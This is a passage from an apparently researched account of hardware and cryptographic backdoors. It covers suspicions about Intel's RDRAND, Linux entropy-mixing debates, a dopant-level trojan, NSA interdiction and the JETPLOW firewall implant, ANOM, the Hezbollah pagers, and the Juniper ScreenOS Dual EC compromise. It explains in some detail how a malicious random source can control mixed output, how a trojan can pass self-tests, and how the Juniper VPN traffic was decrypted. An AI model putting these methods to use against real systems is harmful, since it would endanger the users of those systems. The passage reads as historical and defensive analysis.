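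Another contributor, using the pseudonym George Spelvin, described a backdoor that keeps almost all of Intel's design. In the scheme of Spelvin (2011), in *random*, the chip lets 40 bits of noise into the seed and replaces the rest with a fixed pattern. Someone who knows the fixed part has about 2⁴⁰, or a trillion, seeds to try. Someone who does not can only restart the machine again and again until its first output repeats. When there are N equally likely values, a repeat typically appears after about √N draws, which here means

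√(2⁴⁰) = 2²⁰ ≈ 1 million restarts.

At a minute each, that would take one machine almost two years. Spelvin did not think it likely that Intel had done this, but he wanted the company to give users the raw noise and document how it changes with temperature and voltage, because a formula could hardly imitate all of those effects. Metzger (2013), in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, made the same request. He wrote that he trusted the engineers but did not want to have to trust everyone in a long supply chain.

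Intel had commissioned a review from Cryptography Research, but it did not satisfy Bill Cox, an engineer who tried to simulate the noise circuit. Cox (2013), in *'We cannot trust' Intel and Via's chip-based crypto, FreeBSD developers say*, complained that the reviewers gave no figures for the amount of noise. He suspected that dips in the supply voltage could decide many of the bits, and noted that the AES step would hide any such weakness. *Randomness generation*, a set of slides by Bernstein and Lange (2014), shows that the review also cited unpublished Intel documents. Cryptography Research itself called it "most prudent" to combine RDRAND with other sources.

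Johnston replied that he had examined his generator with electron microscopes and probes, and that nobody had pressured him to weaken it. He added that anyone subverting an Intel processor would have better targets, such as its microcode, the instructions that control how the chip carries out each operation. His account is first-hand evidence about his own conduct and the chips he examined, but it cannot rule out that someone else altered other chips.

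### The argument in the Linux kernel

Linux programs usually get random numbers from the kernel through the files /dev/random and /dev/urandom. The kernel collects unpredictable data, such as the timing of keystrokes, in a pool and hashes the pool to produce its output. In July 2011 the developers discussed a patch that would let the kernel use RDRAND too. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, argued that they could depend on the instruction even if they worried about the NSA, because the kernel would still do its own hashing and keep its other sources. He also thought Intel would be very embarrassed if anyone caught it cheating, since the instruction was "public and testable". He particularly wanted RDRAND for start-up, when a machine has had little time to collect randomness.

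Ts'o rejected the claim that anyone could test the instruction but agreed to use it if the kernel hashed its output into the pool. He suggested that American government users could safely use the output directly, while other governments would probably prefer to mix it.

Linux seems for a while to have let Intel's RDRAND instruction override all the other inputs to the kernel's random number generator instead of mixing it with them, according to a mailing-list post titled *Trojan hardware RDRAND*. In July 2012 Ts'o proposed a separate function for raw hardware output, so that the kernel's ordinary function would no longer return it. Torvalds again appealed to Intel's reputation, saying that a backdoor would give the company a "huge black eye". Matt Mackall, who had maintained the kernel's generator for years, replied in *random* (2012) that the big American telephone companies had suffered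 no such damage when they were caught helping the NSA to spy on Americans. Congress had changed the law to protect them. Mackall thought Intel's hardware was very probably free of backdoors, but he did not think that was good enough for security. He wrote that a single well-placed engineer could insert a backdoor without the company's involvement.

Mackall's argument was stronger. Fear of embarrassment deters a company from adding a backdoor only if someone is likely to discover it, and Ts'o had already described a backdoor that no test would find.

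After the Snowden disclosures in 2013, Kyle Condon, from Britain, started a petition to remove Intel's RDRAND instruction from Linux's /dev/random. Linus Torvalds called the petitioners ignorant and wrote that RDRAND was one of many inputs, so it would improve the result even if it had an NSA backdoor. The petition closed with five signatures, according to Linux Magazine's *Linus Says No Backdoor in Linux*. Meanwhile, Theodore Ts'o said he was glad he had resisted pressure from Intel's engineers to make /dev/random depend on RDRAND alone.

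FreeBSD, another free operating system, also began mixing hardware output with other sources of randomness. It had been passing that output straight to programs, but in December 2013 the press reported its developers' view that "we cannot trust" the generators in Intel's and Via's chips. From version 10, they fed the output into FreeBSD's own software generator, Yarrow, instead.

### When mixing protects

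Suppose the kernel has a secret random value h from its other sources, and the processor supplies r. The simplest way to mix them is

output = h ⊕ r.

If h is completely unpredictable and r does not depend on it, the output is also unpredictable, even to someone who knows r. Against a chip that merely delivers an encrypted counter, Torvalds was therefore right. But a malicious chip that can see h could return r = h ⊕ v, where v is a value the attacker has chosen. The output would then be

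h ⊕ (h ⊕ v) = v,

and the other sources would contribute nothing.

The kernel was open to this attack when Torvalds dismissed the petition. It hashed its pool and then added RDRAND's output last, when the hash was already in the processor's registers. A reader explained the danger in a comment on Schneier's blog post of September 2013. That December the programmer Taylor Hornby showed with a simple proof of concept that /dev/urandom would output only the letter A if RDRAND returned the contents of one register combined with a fixed pattern. The problem affected kernels up to version 3.12.3. Ts'o then made RDRAND's output the starting value of the hash, so that the kernel processed the pool after it.

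A hash prevents this cancellation but still leaves a malicious source some control, as Bernstein explained on the cr.yp.to blog (2014). Suppose the kernel computes H(x, y, z), where x and y are honest inputs and z comes from a device that can read them. The device picks a random z, computes the hash, and tries again until the result begins with four zero bits. This takes 2⁴ = 16 tries on average, and each further bit doubles the work. The device does not alter x or y, so checking them for tampering would not reveal the attack.

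Some widely used signature schemes, including ECDSA, need a new secret number for every signature. An attacker who can predict the first four bits of each number can calculate the signing key after a fairly small number of signatures. A compromised device could avoid suspicion by taking those bits from an encrypted sequence that only the attacker recognizes, rather than setting them to zero every time.

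Bernstein proposed collecting enough entropy once and deriving everything else from it by a fixed formula, because every later addition gives a malicious source another opportunity to attack. He also advised reading the most suspect source first, before there is any other input for it to observe. Kelsey (2014), in *Entropy Attacks!*, applied this advice to Intel, suggesting that a system start with 256 bits from RDRAND and then gather the rest. He thought the precaution was probably pointless, since a malicious processor could do worse.

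Systems add fresh entropy so that they can recover after an intruder has seen the generator's internal state. Dan Brown, who had described the Dual EC backdoor for Certicom, observed in *Discussion* (2014) that a measure against one unusual attack may weaken the defence against another. Bernstein answered that an intruder who can see the generator's state has probably also seen the machine's long-term keys, so recovery gains little.

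How well mixing works also depends on the mixing function. Schneier on Security's *Insecurities in the Linux /dev/random* (2013) quotes a study which found that Linux did not accumulate entropy properly, because of flaws in that function and in how the kernel estimated entropy. In 2022 Jason Donenfeld, by then a maintainer of the kernel's generator, replaced the old mixing function, which was linear, with BLAKE2s, a modern hash. Bernstein notes that a linear function can give a malicious source full control of the result, whereas a modern hash gives it only the partial control described above.

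At start-up, the Linux kernel may have very little to mix RDRAND's output with. In 2018 it gained a setting for whether to count that output as entropy at this stage. If the setting is off, the kernel still mixes the output in but waits for other sources before treating its generator as ready. Since late 2022 the setting has been on by default, and anyone who distrusts the processor has to turn it off when starting the machine.

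### A trojan in the doping

The doping trojan that Schneier discussed came from Becker and colleagues, who presented it at a conference in August 2013. Someone at the factory would use it to sabotage a generator like Intel's. Doping creates n-type and p-type regions, which carry current differently. In one kind of transistor, p-type contacts sit in an n-type area connected to the power supply. If the factory makes the contacts n-type too, they connect directly to the supply, and the output is stuck at 1. A similar change in the partner transistor cuts it off from ground.

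The team applied this to flip-flops, the cells that store single bits. They had to alter only four of the 32 transistors in a cell to hold its value constant. The other 28 kept switching as usual, so the cell's power consumption fell only slightly.

In the rate matcher, the trojan fixes all 128 bits of the key K and all but n bits of the counter c, so each random number depends on n unknown bits and on constants the attacker chose. With n = 32, the attacker has 2³² possibilities to try instead of 2¹²⁸. AES scrambles its input so thoroughly that the output still looks random, and the output passed NIST's suite of statistical tests.

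The sabotaged chip must also pass its self-test. At power-up, the test replaces the noise with a fixed stream of bits, runs the generator, and compares a 32-bit checksum of the last four outputs with a stored value. The trojan changes the outputs, but the attacker can choose the constants, and each choice has a 1 in 2³² chance of producing the right checksum. A few billion simulated attempts should find a set that works. With those constants, the test still catches ordinary faults. If the attacker disabled the test instead, factory staff would become suspicious when it never reported a defective chip.

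Intel relied on this self-test alone, so a trojan that passed it would also pass the factory's check of the generator. Nicholas Weaver noted in a comment on Schneier's post that a connection for reading the complete output would have exposed the stuck bits.

The 32-bit version has a weakness that Spelvin's design avoids. It can produce only 2³² different 128-bit numbers, so one should repeat after about 80,000 outputs, whereas an untampered generator would practically never repeat one. An evaluator who looked for repeats could find this in seconds. The attacker can make repeats rarer by leaving more bits free, but each extra bit doubles the work of guessing the numbers. Passing NIST's tests therefore shows only that routine certification would miss the trojan.

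Becker and colleagues built a second trojan that leaves a circuit's logic unchanged. They altered two gates in an encryption circuit so that its power consumption revealed the key to anyone who knew what to measure. In simulations, common power-analysis attacks were no more effective than before, so an evaluator using them would not have noticed the change.

All of this was laboratory work and is not evidence against Intel. The team reconstructed the generator from public descriptions and used transistor layouts from an open library. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2013) state in their conference slides that nobody had yet found a "real" hardware trojan and that all examples came from academia. They expected an attacker to struggle most with reverse-engineering the design and learning how the factory tests it. The doping is less of an obstacle, because companies already sell a similar technique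 for hiding circuits from copyists. Becker and colleagues thought optical inspection would miss their changes, but later researchers found imaging methods that can reveal doping.

### Accidental failures at AMD

AMD's processors also have RDRAND, and their faults give a rough idea of how quickly people notice a broken generator. In 2019, the instruction on new Ryzen 3000 processors reported success but always returned a number with every bit set to 1. Many Linux machines would not start. According to LinuxReviews' *AMD Ryzen 3000 series CPUs can't do Random on boot*, this was because systemd, the program that starts the rest of the system, called RDRAND directly when the kernel did not yet have enough entropy. An earlier fault had affected older AMD chips when they woke from sleep.

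The game Destiny 2 also failed on the new processors, and PC Gamer's *BIOS updates are coming to fix Destiny 2 and Linux boot issues* quotes AMD's announcement of a firmware fix. Launchpad's *AMD Ryzen 3000 series fails to boot* records that Ubuntu, a version of Linux, changed systemd to ignore the known faulty values and use another source of random numbers.

The 2025 fault was harder to detect. It affected RDSEED, a related instruction that supplies seeds for other random number generators. RDSEED is supposed to report a failure when it has no fresh randomness. Price (2025), in *x86/amd*, put heavy loads on AMD's Zen 5 processors and found that more than a tenth of the results reported as successful were zero. A sound 32-bit generator would return zero about once in 4.3 billion calls. These processors had been on sale for over a year. AMD confirmed that the fault affected the 16-bit and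 32-bit forms of RDSEED but not the 64-bit form, and released fixes between October and December.

The Linux kernel was in little danger because it combined sources of randomness and collected more than it needed. Donenfeld calculated that even if RDSEED were its only source and a tenth of the output were zeros, almost 690 bits would remain, over two and a half times what the generator requires. Programs that called the instruction directly had less protection. The kernel developers disabled RDSEED on Zen 5 processors without the fix (Price, 2025, *x86/CPU/AMD*). Some users of CachyOS, a Linux distribution, then could not reach their desktops because the software that draws its windows would not run without the instruction.

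Users could notice both faults because the bad values reached software unencrypted. Donenfeld worried that RDRAND might have the same problem, since it takes its seeds from the same source. RDRAND's key might then contain runs of zeros, while AES made the output look random. An accidental fault at that point would be as hard to detect from outside as Spelvin's deliberate one, so the failure to find a backdoor in Intel's RDRAND is only weak evidence that there is none. In the discussion of a revised version of Price's patch, Donenfeld asked AMD whether RDRAND was affected. Borislav Petkov of AMD answered that as far as he knew it was not.

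## NSA interception of shipped equipment and later front-company sales, 2010–2024

The suspicion of Intel's random number generator rested on what someone at a factory could have done. The evidence for interdiction, the interception of equipment during shipping, is much stronger because NSA staff described the practice to colleagues and photographed it. In June 2010, a manager in Tailored Access Operations (TAO), the agency's hacking unit, explained the method in an internal newsletter article, *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets*. SIGINT (signals intelligence) is intelligence from intercepted communications.

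### From the parcel to the call back

The agency intercepted servers, routers and other network devices being shipped to its targets and diverted them to a secret location. TAO staff there installed beacon implants, repacked the devices and sent them on to the original destination. Once the customer starts using the device, the beacon contacts the NSA's covert servers, and operators can use the connection to break further into the device and explore the network around it. One photograph in the newsletter shows staff carefully opening a package, and another shows a "load station", where they implant the beacon. The article does not specify whether the beacons were hardware or software. According to Der Spiegel's *Inside TAO Documents Reveal Top NSA Hacking Unit* (2013), agents at these stations load malware or install hardware components.

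The newsletter's example is the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment, the state telephone company. The NSA knew the company would use the devices in its internet backbone. Several months after the agency altered them, a beacon called back, and TAO discovered that Syria's mobile phone network used the same backbone. The agency had never broken into the mobile network before, and the author called the new access "a real coup". TAO could now automatically copy records showing which subscribers called each other and where they were. It also used this access to reach the records of other mobile networks in the region and a telephone switch that gave it the content of targets' calls.

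The newsletter does not name the manufacturer of the Syrian devices, though journalists often describe them as Cisco routers, as Schneier did in 2019. The link to Cisco, the American network equipment maker, comes from the photographs. *In Letter to Obama, Cisco CEO Complains About NSA Allegations* (Hesseldahl, 2014) notes that the photographs appear to show technicians working with Cisco equipment, but that nobody had independently verified them.

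An NSA manager ranked supply-chain interdiction among "some of the most productive operations in TAO" because it placed access points inside networks that were otherwise hard to enter. The manager was judging their own unit, although the Syrian example supports the assessment. When Der Spiegel asked the NSA about TAO in 2013, officials said they would not discuss specific allegations.

The Intercept's *Everybody Does It*, a review of documents leaked by Snowden, describes a second case. According to a 2013 slide, the NSA first studied in detail how a target bought its hardware. When the target ordered equipment from a manufacturer in China for an internet telephone network that carried classified calls, the NSA intercepted the order at an "overseas location" and added beacons. The target's name is not public.

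### JETPLOW and the implant catalogue

In December 2013 Der Spiegel published 49 pages of an internal NSA catalogue from which the agency's staff could order implants to place inside devices. Most of the implants were for American equipment, including Cisco's and Dell's, but some were for Huawei's. The magazine's source was probably someone other than Snowden. Many entries dated from 2008, and Der Spiegel's *NSA’s Secret Toolbox* warns that the published pages were very likely far from complete.

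JETPLOW was an implant for Cisco's PIX and ASA firewalls, which filter the traffic between a network and the outside world. *JETPLOW* (Schneier, 2014) reproduces the implant's entry. Operators controlled the firewall with another NSA program, BANANAGLEE, which by itself lasted only until the next restart. JETPLOW's main purpose was to keep BANANAGLEE in place after restarts. *The Equation Group's Firewall Exploit Chain* (McAuley, 2022) lists BANANAGLEE modules that could capture traffic, copy packets to a third party and change the firewall's rules.

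JETPLOW sat in the firmware that loads the firewall's operating system into memory, and altered the system during loading. If an administrator who suspected an intrusion replaced the operating system with a clean copy from Cisco, the infected firmware would alter that copy at the next start and restore BANANAGLEE. If BANANAGLEE did not support the new version, JETPLOW could install a simpler backdoor through which the operators could later regain full access.

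Other entries described similar persistence on other makers' equipment. FEEDTROUGH kept implants on Juniper firewalls through restarts and software upgrades, but only if the firewall's operating system was in its database (Schneier 2014, *FEEDTROUGH*). The NSA claimed that HALLUXWATER, its implant for Huawei's Eudemon firewalls, also survived automatic upgrades of the boot ROM, the chip holding the start-up code.

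JETPLOW needed no added chip, and its listed unit cost was $0. Operators could install it over the network if BANANAGLEE was already running on the firewall. The entry does not mention interdiction, so it does not show that the NSA put JETPLOW into intercepted parcels. However, The Intercept reports that a 2007 TAO presentation described covertly altering firmware either over a network "or by physical interdiction".

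Later evidence supports the entry's authenticity. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a collection of hacking tools, and Cisco (2016) found JETPLOW among them. The Intercept (2016) traced the collection to the NSA through a different tool, SECONDDATE. A secret NSA manual contained a 16-character string for operators to use in tracking that tool, and the same string appeared in 14 of the leaked files. McAuley then tried the tools on Cisco firewalls in a laboratory and took control of an old PIX model, but he could not install BANANAGLEE or JETPLOW because the leak lacked the program that builds the BANANAGLEE implant. JETPLOW's existence is therefore documented, but the claim that it survives a reinstall rests on the NSA's own description.

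### Volumes, success rates and models

The newsletter does not state how many parcels the NSA had opened, how often its beacons called back or which models it had altered. According to Dark Reading's *NSA Reportedly Adds Backdoors To US-Made Routers*, the journalist Glenn Greenwald, who first published the article in May 2014, wrote that the agency "routinely" intercepted equipment, but that word is his. The catalogue does list the firewalls JETPLOW worked on, which were the 500-series PIX and five ASA models. The note "widely deployed" beside them gives no figure and does not distinguish firewalls altered in transit from those infected over a network.

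The newsletter also does not explain how the NSA obtained the parcels. According to The Intercept (2014), other documents suggest that clandestine agents may have intercepted and altered some equipment in the field. A 2011 presentation describes about 80 joint NSA-CIA spying sites in American diplomatic buildings abroad as places where supply-chain "opportunities" arose.

In a later review, The Intercept judged supply-chain operations rare compared with phishing and other attacks over the internet. That fits the 2007 presentation, which describes the NSA using them to reach "isolated or complex networks". Trammell Hudson, a security researcher quoted in the review, found it puzzling that so few firmware attacks had been discovered. He thought that either the industry was bad at detecting them or spies used them only against carefully chosen targets. The public record doesn't show which explanation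 is right, because most owners can't tell a device with a successful implant from an unaltered one.

### Cisco's letter and its decoy addresses

Cisco published its assessment, *Customer Recommendations*, on 16 May 2014, three days after Greenwald's book came out. The company stated that it did not work with any government to weaken its products, though nobody had accused it of cooperating. It concluded that the newsletter contained no information about specific Cisco products or the techniques used, and disclosed no new vulnerabilities. This was a fair reading of the newsletter, but the assessment did not address the catalogue published less than five months earlier, which had named Cisco firewalls and outlined a technique.

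Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, had written to President Obama the day before. Scuiletti (2014), in *Cisco CEO asks Obama to curb NSA surveillance*, quotes him: "We simply cannot operate this way". Chambers warned that the practice, if the reports were true, would undermine confidence in American technology companies, and he asked for new standards of conduct. At a conference in San Francisco the following week, he proposed rules among countries "saying we won't mess with the supply chain", according to Network Computing's *NSA Reports Prompt Chambers To Ask Obama For Changes*. Techdirt's *Cisco Shipping Hardware To Bogus Addresses To Throw Off NSA Intercept-And-Implant Efforts* reported that ten months later Cisco had received no direct response.

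In March 2015 Cisco's security chief, John Stewart, said the company would ship equipment for its most sensitive customers to addresses unconnected to them. An agency would then have to intercept every parcel to be sure of finding the right one. Some customers preferred to drive to a distributor and collect their hardware. Stewart acknowledged that some risk would remain, according to The Register's *Cisco posts kit to empty houses to dodge NSA chop shops* (2015).

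A false address helps only if the agency selects parcels by destination. In the internet telephone case, the NSA had studied the buyer's purchasing closely, so it might have recognized an order sent to any address. A buyer who collects the equipment in person avoids the last stage of shipping, but the agency could still intercept the equipment on its way to the distributor.

### What a customer could check

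Cisco had also searched its own routers for spy chips and found none, but Stewart acknowledged that the company did not know what an NSA implant would look like. Customers do not know either, and each check they can run covers only part of the device.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting seals and packaging | Clumsy opening | Careful opening and resealing |
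| Comparing the stored operating system with Cisco's original | An altered file | JETPLOW, which alters the system only as it loads |
| Comparing the running memory with a clean copy | Changes to the running system | An implant that falsifies the copy, or separate hardware |
| Checking signatures at start-up | Altered firmware or system files | Added hardware that leaves the signed code alone |
| Monitoring traffic from another device | A beacon's call | A silent beacon, or a call disguised as normal traffic |
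| Taking the device apart | Extra components | Malicious firmware in genuine components |

Signature checking is the most direct defence against JETPLOW. In newer Cisco devices with Secure Boot, the root of trust for these checks is dedicated hardware. If a check fails, the device stops and waits for the operator. The older firewalls in the catalogue had no such check and loaded whatever their firmware supplied.

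Monitoring traffic works whether the implant is in hardware or software, but a test on delivery would probably have missed the Syrian beacon, which took months to contact its operators. Implant traffic can also be hard to recognize. McAuley found signs in the leaked tools that operators sent commands through the port VPN connections normally use, probably to disguise them. He also found that the exchange always began with a 21-byte message and a 17-byte reply, each with a fixed first byte. A filter can easily recognize that pattern, but defenders learned of it only from the leak.

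Whether a restart removes a backdoor depends on the backdoor and the kind of restart. In April 2026 the American and British cyber security agencies described FIRESTARTER, a backdoor on Cisco firewalls that survives firmware updates and ordinary restarts. Eclypsium, a firmware security company, reports that the only way to remove it is to cut the power completely. The NSA's JETPLOW implant would have survived a power cut too, because firmware keeps its contents without power.

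Checking a device for tampering by taking it apart requires a trustworthy example for comparison. The hardware specialist Joe FitzPatrick told The Intercept that only in-depth destructive testing could show that a server had not been tampered with, and that establishing a reliable reference was "difficult to impossible". Testing one router this way also cannot establish with certainty whether another has been altered.

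### When the state is the seller

A state that sells equipment doesn't need to intercept shipments, as the CIA and BND had shown with Crypto AG. The Intercept found two lesser-known examples in US intelligence agencies' internal wiki. According to the wiki, the BND had set up front companies by 2005 to gain access to computer components. The wiki also says that French intelligence supplied computers and fax machines to Senegal's security services from 2002 and could read everything on them by 2004. The Senegalese case remains alleged, because the wiki relied on a source with indirect access and the French service declined to comment. Governments have acknowledged their role in two more recent cases.

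The first was ANOM, an encrypted messaging service that the FBI secretly ran on specially prepared phones from 2018 to 2021. In March 2018, American authorities had arrested the head of Phantom Secure, a Canadian company that sold encrypted phones to criminals. According to an FBI affidavit made public in June 2021, someone who had distributed Phantom Secure phones and was developing a successor offered the new phone to the FBI, which paid this person $120,000 plus expenses. The trial began in Australia with about 50 phones, and criminal distributors who trusted this person then spread the phones further.

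The FBI, the Australian Federal Police and the seller built a master key into the encryption system. Whenever a user outside the United States sent a message, the phone also sent a hidden copy to a server, which decrypted it and encrypted it again with an FBI key. A second server, owned by the FBI, then decrypted the copy. The intended recipient got the message as usual, so exchanging test messages would not have revealed the copying.

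On 8 June 2021 the FBI, the Australian police and the European police agency Europol announced the ANOM operation. The US Justice Department said it involved more than 12,000 devices, 300 criminal groups and 100 countries, and had collected 27 million messages. Europol counted more than 800 arrests. The backdoor is documented in court papers and in public statements by the people who ran ANOM.

In the second case, the seller wanted to injure the users. On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement and political party, exploded at almost the same time. Hand-held radios exploded the next day. The attacks killed about 40 people, including at least two children, and wounded about 3,000. Gold Apollo, the Taiwanese company whose brand was on the pagers, said that BAC Consulting in Budapest had made them under licence.

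Two retired officers of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, told the American television programme 60 Minutes in December 2024 that Mossad had made the devices, 5,000 pagers and more than 16,000 radios, and sold them through shell companies. Reuters had reported in October that each pager's battery pack hid a thin sheet of explosive between two cells, and that Hezbollah had passed pagers through airport scanners without setting off an alarm.

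Israel did not claim responsibility at first, but on 10 November 2024 a spokesman for Prime Minister Netanyahu confirmed that Netanyahu had approved the pager operation. Israel's responsibility is therefore documented, but accounts of how the devices were made and sold still depend largely on retired officers and unnamed sources. The pagers were not backdoors, because they were built for sabotage rather than surveillance and their explosive did not bypass any security function. The radios may have served both purposes, since the Washington Post reported that Israel had used them to eavesdrop on Hezbollah for nine years before detonating them.

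## The Juniper ScreenOS compromise, 2008–2021

Intruders altered Juniper Networks' firewall software without the company's knowledge, and Juniper then shipped it to customers, whereas in the ANOM and pager cases the state controlled the seller. On 17 December 2015, Juniper's chief information officer, Bob Worrall, wrote in *Important Announcement about ScreenOS®* that an internal code review had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS, the operating system of the company's NetScreen firewalls. A "knowledgeable attacker" could use it to take control of a firewall or decrypt its VPN connections. Worrall urged customers to install repaired versions at once and said Juniper had received no reports of anyone exploiting the weaknesses.

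### A hidden password and a changed constant

The announcement covered two backdoors, a master password for administrator access and a weakness in the VPN. Juniper's security advisory, quoted by CERT/CC, described the VPN weakness as "independent of the first issue".

An employee of the Dutch security firm Fox-IT said the firm had found the password in six hours. Juniper had made the search easier by reissuing older versions of ScreenOS with the unauthorized code removed and little else changed, so analysts could compare the original and repaired versions. According to *CVE-2015-7755* (2015), by the security company Rapid7, the altered login routine also compared the password entered with a fixed string of characters. The string looked like one of the code's many templates for debugging messages, presumably so that programmers would overlook it. Anyone who entered it as the password with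 any username, valid or not, got full control of the firewall. Rapid7 found about 26,000 NetScreen devices that accepted logins from the internet. An intruder could delete the login record afterwards, unless the firewall also sent its logs to another machine.

The VPN backdoor was subtler. On 18 December the researcher Ralf-Philipp Weinmann pointed to an error message in the firmware, "EC PRNG KAT failure", which suggested a random number generator based on elliptic curves (ImperialViolet's *Juniper* (2015)). The generator was Dual EC, but ScreenOS used a point Q that Juniper called self-generated instead of the NSA's Q from the standard. In 2012 somebody replaced the x-coordinate of Juniper's Q. The only other change was to the expected answer in the generator's self-test, which would otherwise have failed. If the intruder chose the new Q so as to know the matching secret number d, they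 could predict the generator's output from a short sample.

| ScreenOS versions | Q in the software | Hidden password |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1 | None, because it did not use Dual EC | No |
| 6.2.0 up to r14, 6.3.0 up to r11 | Juniper's | No |
| 6.2.0r15 to r18, 6.3.0r12 to r16 | The intruder's | No |
| 6.3.0r17 to r20 | The intruder's | Yes |
| First repaired versions, December 2015 | Juniper's again | No |

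### The generator that never ran

ScreenOS should have been safe even from someone who knew d. In October 2013, after NIST had advised against Dual EC, Juniper published an article describing two safeguards. One was the self-generated Q, and the other was a second generator, X9.31, which took its seed and key from Dual EC and produced the numbers that the rest of the software used. The attack requires raw Dual EC output, which an eavesdropper would therefore never see.

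Both claims were wrong. By 2013 ScreenOS was shipping with the intruder's Q, and the second generator had not worked since Juniper introduced Dual EC in version 6.2 in October 2008. Juniper would not explain what had happened, so Checkoway and colleagues worked this out from dozens of firmware versions in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*.

When part of ScreenOS needs random numbers, it calls a routine that fills a 32-byte store in memory. A counter keeps track of how many bytes X9.31 has written there. The code listing in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* shows these steps:

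1. The routine sets the counter to 0.
2. It calls a second routine to give X9.31 a new seed and key. The second routine puts 32 bytes of Dual EC output in the same store, copies 8 of them as the seed and 24 as the key, and sets the counter to 32.
3. The first routine runs X9.31 repeatedly, replacing 8 bytes each time, for as long as the counter is 31 or less.

The counter is already at 32, so step 3 never runs. The software that requested random numbers gets the bytes left over from step 2, which are raw Dual EC output.

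In version 6.1 the counter belonged to the first routine alone, so no other routine could change it. That version also reseeded X9.31 only once every 10,000 calls, while version 6.2 reseeded it on every call and so skipped X9.31 every time. Several experienced researchers who suspected a bug in the routine missed the error until one of them, Willem Pinckaers, noticed the shared counter. The laboratory that tested ScreenOS for government certification also failed to notice that X9.31 never ran.

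### What a listener could see

The attacker still needs to see enough of the raw output. The x-coordinate of a point on the curve is 32 bytes long, and any bytes the attacker cannot see must be guessed. Version 6.1 sent 20-byte nonces when it set up a VPN connection, but version 6.2 sent 32-byte ones. These contained 30 bytes from one point, which is all that Dual EC releases, and 2 bytes from the next. The change reduced the number of possibilities for the missing bytes from

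2^(8 × 12) = 2⁹⁶ ≈ 8 × 10²⁸ to 2^(8 × 2) = 2¹⁶ = 65,536.

The attacker can use the extra 2 bytes to eliminate wrong guesses. VPN standards allow nonces of 8 to 256 bytes, and a scan of the internet found that most devices used 20. Checkoway and colleagues know of no cryptographic advantage to longer nonces.

The attack also depends on the order in which the firewall generates its numbers. The two machines agree on a key through a Diffie–Hellman exchange, in which each picks a secret number, sends a value calculated from it, and combines its own secret with the other's value to get the same key. The attacker needs the firewall's secret number, but someone who has recovered Dual EC's state from a nonce can calculate only what the generator produced afterwards. ScreenOS puts the Diffie–Hellman value before the nonce in its messages, so a reader of that part of the code would assume that the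 secret number was generated first and could not be calculated from the nonce.

ScreenOS 6.2 usually generated the nonce for an exchange before the secret number. This version introduced a queue of nonces prepared in advance, and it refilled that queue before the queues of secret numbers. In a simplified example, the generator's first four values after start-up become nonces, and the fifth and sixth become secret numbers. The first exchange uses value 1 as its nonce and value 5 as its secret number, so the attacker recovers the generator's state from value 1 and runs the generator forward to value 5. If a burst of connections empties the queues, the order can be reversed, and the attacker then needs a nonce from an earlier connection.

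With the secret number, the attacker can calculate the keys that protect the second stage of the handshake. That stage contains new nonces and often a new Diffie–Hellman exchange. The attacker uses the same method on them to obtain the keys for the traffic.

Some settings in IKEv1, the older version of the handshake protocol, made the attack harder. It failed if the two machines encrypted their nonces with each other's public keys. If they shared a password instead, the attacker also had to guess it, which was often possible because many customers chose weak ones. Neither obstacle existed in IKEv2, the newer version.

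### The test on a real firewall

To check their analysis, Checkoway and colleagues bought a Juniper SSG 550M. They generated their own d and Q and put their Q into firmware version 6.3.0r12, the first 6.3 release to contain the intruder's Q. They also updated the self-test's expected answer and the firmware's simple checksum. Their device had no certificate for checking Juniper's digital signature, so it accepted the altered firmware.

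The researchers set up three VPN configurations: IKEv1 with a shared password, IKEv1 with a signing certificate, and IKEv2 with a shared password. They connected to each using ordinary VPN software, recorded the traffic, and in all three cases decrypted the connection using only its own packets.

The VPN backdoor is therefore demonstrated. Juniper itself calls the code unauthorized, so there is little doubt, unlike in most such cases, that somebody put it there deliberately. It is unknown whether the intruders read anyone's traffic, and Juniper warned customers that they could not find out. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer emergency team, advised customers to treat all earlier traffic through the affected VPNs as compromised and to change any passwords sent over those connections, since an attacker could decrypt recorded traffic.

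### Replacing the lock

An intruder who wanted the same access to version 6.1 would have had to add Dual EC, stop X9.31 from running and lengthen the nonces. To decrypt single connections, they would also have had to add the nonce queue. By 2012 all of this was in place, and the intruder only had to replace one constant and the matching test answer. On his blog, Cryptography Engineering, Matthew Green, one of Checkoway's co-authors, compared the existing weakness to plumbing and wiring that let attackers "simply walk in and change the drapes".

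Critics of NOBUS ("nobody but us") backdoors usually object that somebody may steal the key. Juniper's intruder did not need the original key, d, because they replaced the Dual EC point Q that it corresponded to. If anyone held d, they might have noticed the change, because their decryption would have stopped working as customers installed the new versions.

Once researchers had published the hidden password, anyone could use it, and CIRCL warned that multiple attackers were doing so. The VPN backdoor remained exclusive to the intruder even after Q was published, because using it required knowing the corresponding d. Whoever might have held the original key could not use it either.

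An intruder who can rewrite a company's source code does not need an existing weakness, as the hidden password shows. But the password required a visible extra comparison in the login code, and each use left at least a temporary record, while a listener who exploited Dual EC left no trace on the firewall. Juniper's code review still found both changes.

A more serious objection is that nobody has shown the original Q to be malicious. If nobody knew the secret value d for it, ScreenOS had a dangerous design before 2012 but no working backdoor, so the intruder did not take one over from the NSA or anyone else. Juniper could have removed the suspicion by generating Q openly, but it has never explained how it chose Q.

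The case counts against NOBUS even if Juniper's Q was innocent. ScreenOS had the structure such a backdoor would need, and any exclusive access it gave lasted only until someone changed a constant. But the case does not prove that the NSA lost control of a backdoor it had been using, which is how some commentators describe it. Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) reports that a 2011 document leaked by Snowden shows that GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, had secret exploits for at least 13 NetScreen models, and that the NSA knew about them. This is evidence that both agencies were interested in these firewalls, but not that either held d.

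Checkoway and colleagues consider the 2008 changes more consequential than the intrusions. As far as they know, Juniper's own engineers made the changes. Each has a possible innocent explanation. The queue, for example, made connections faster, and sharing a counter between routines is a common bad programming practice. It is harder to believe that so many changes useful to an eavesdropper arrived in one release by chance. The weakness has been demonstrated, but the intent behind it is unproven and cannot be determined from the firmware.

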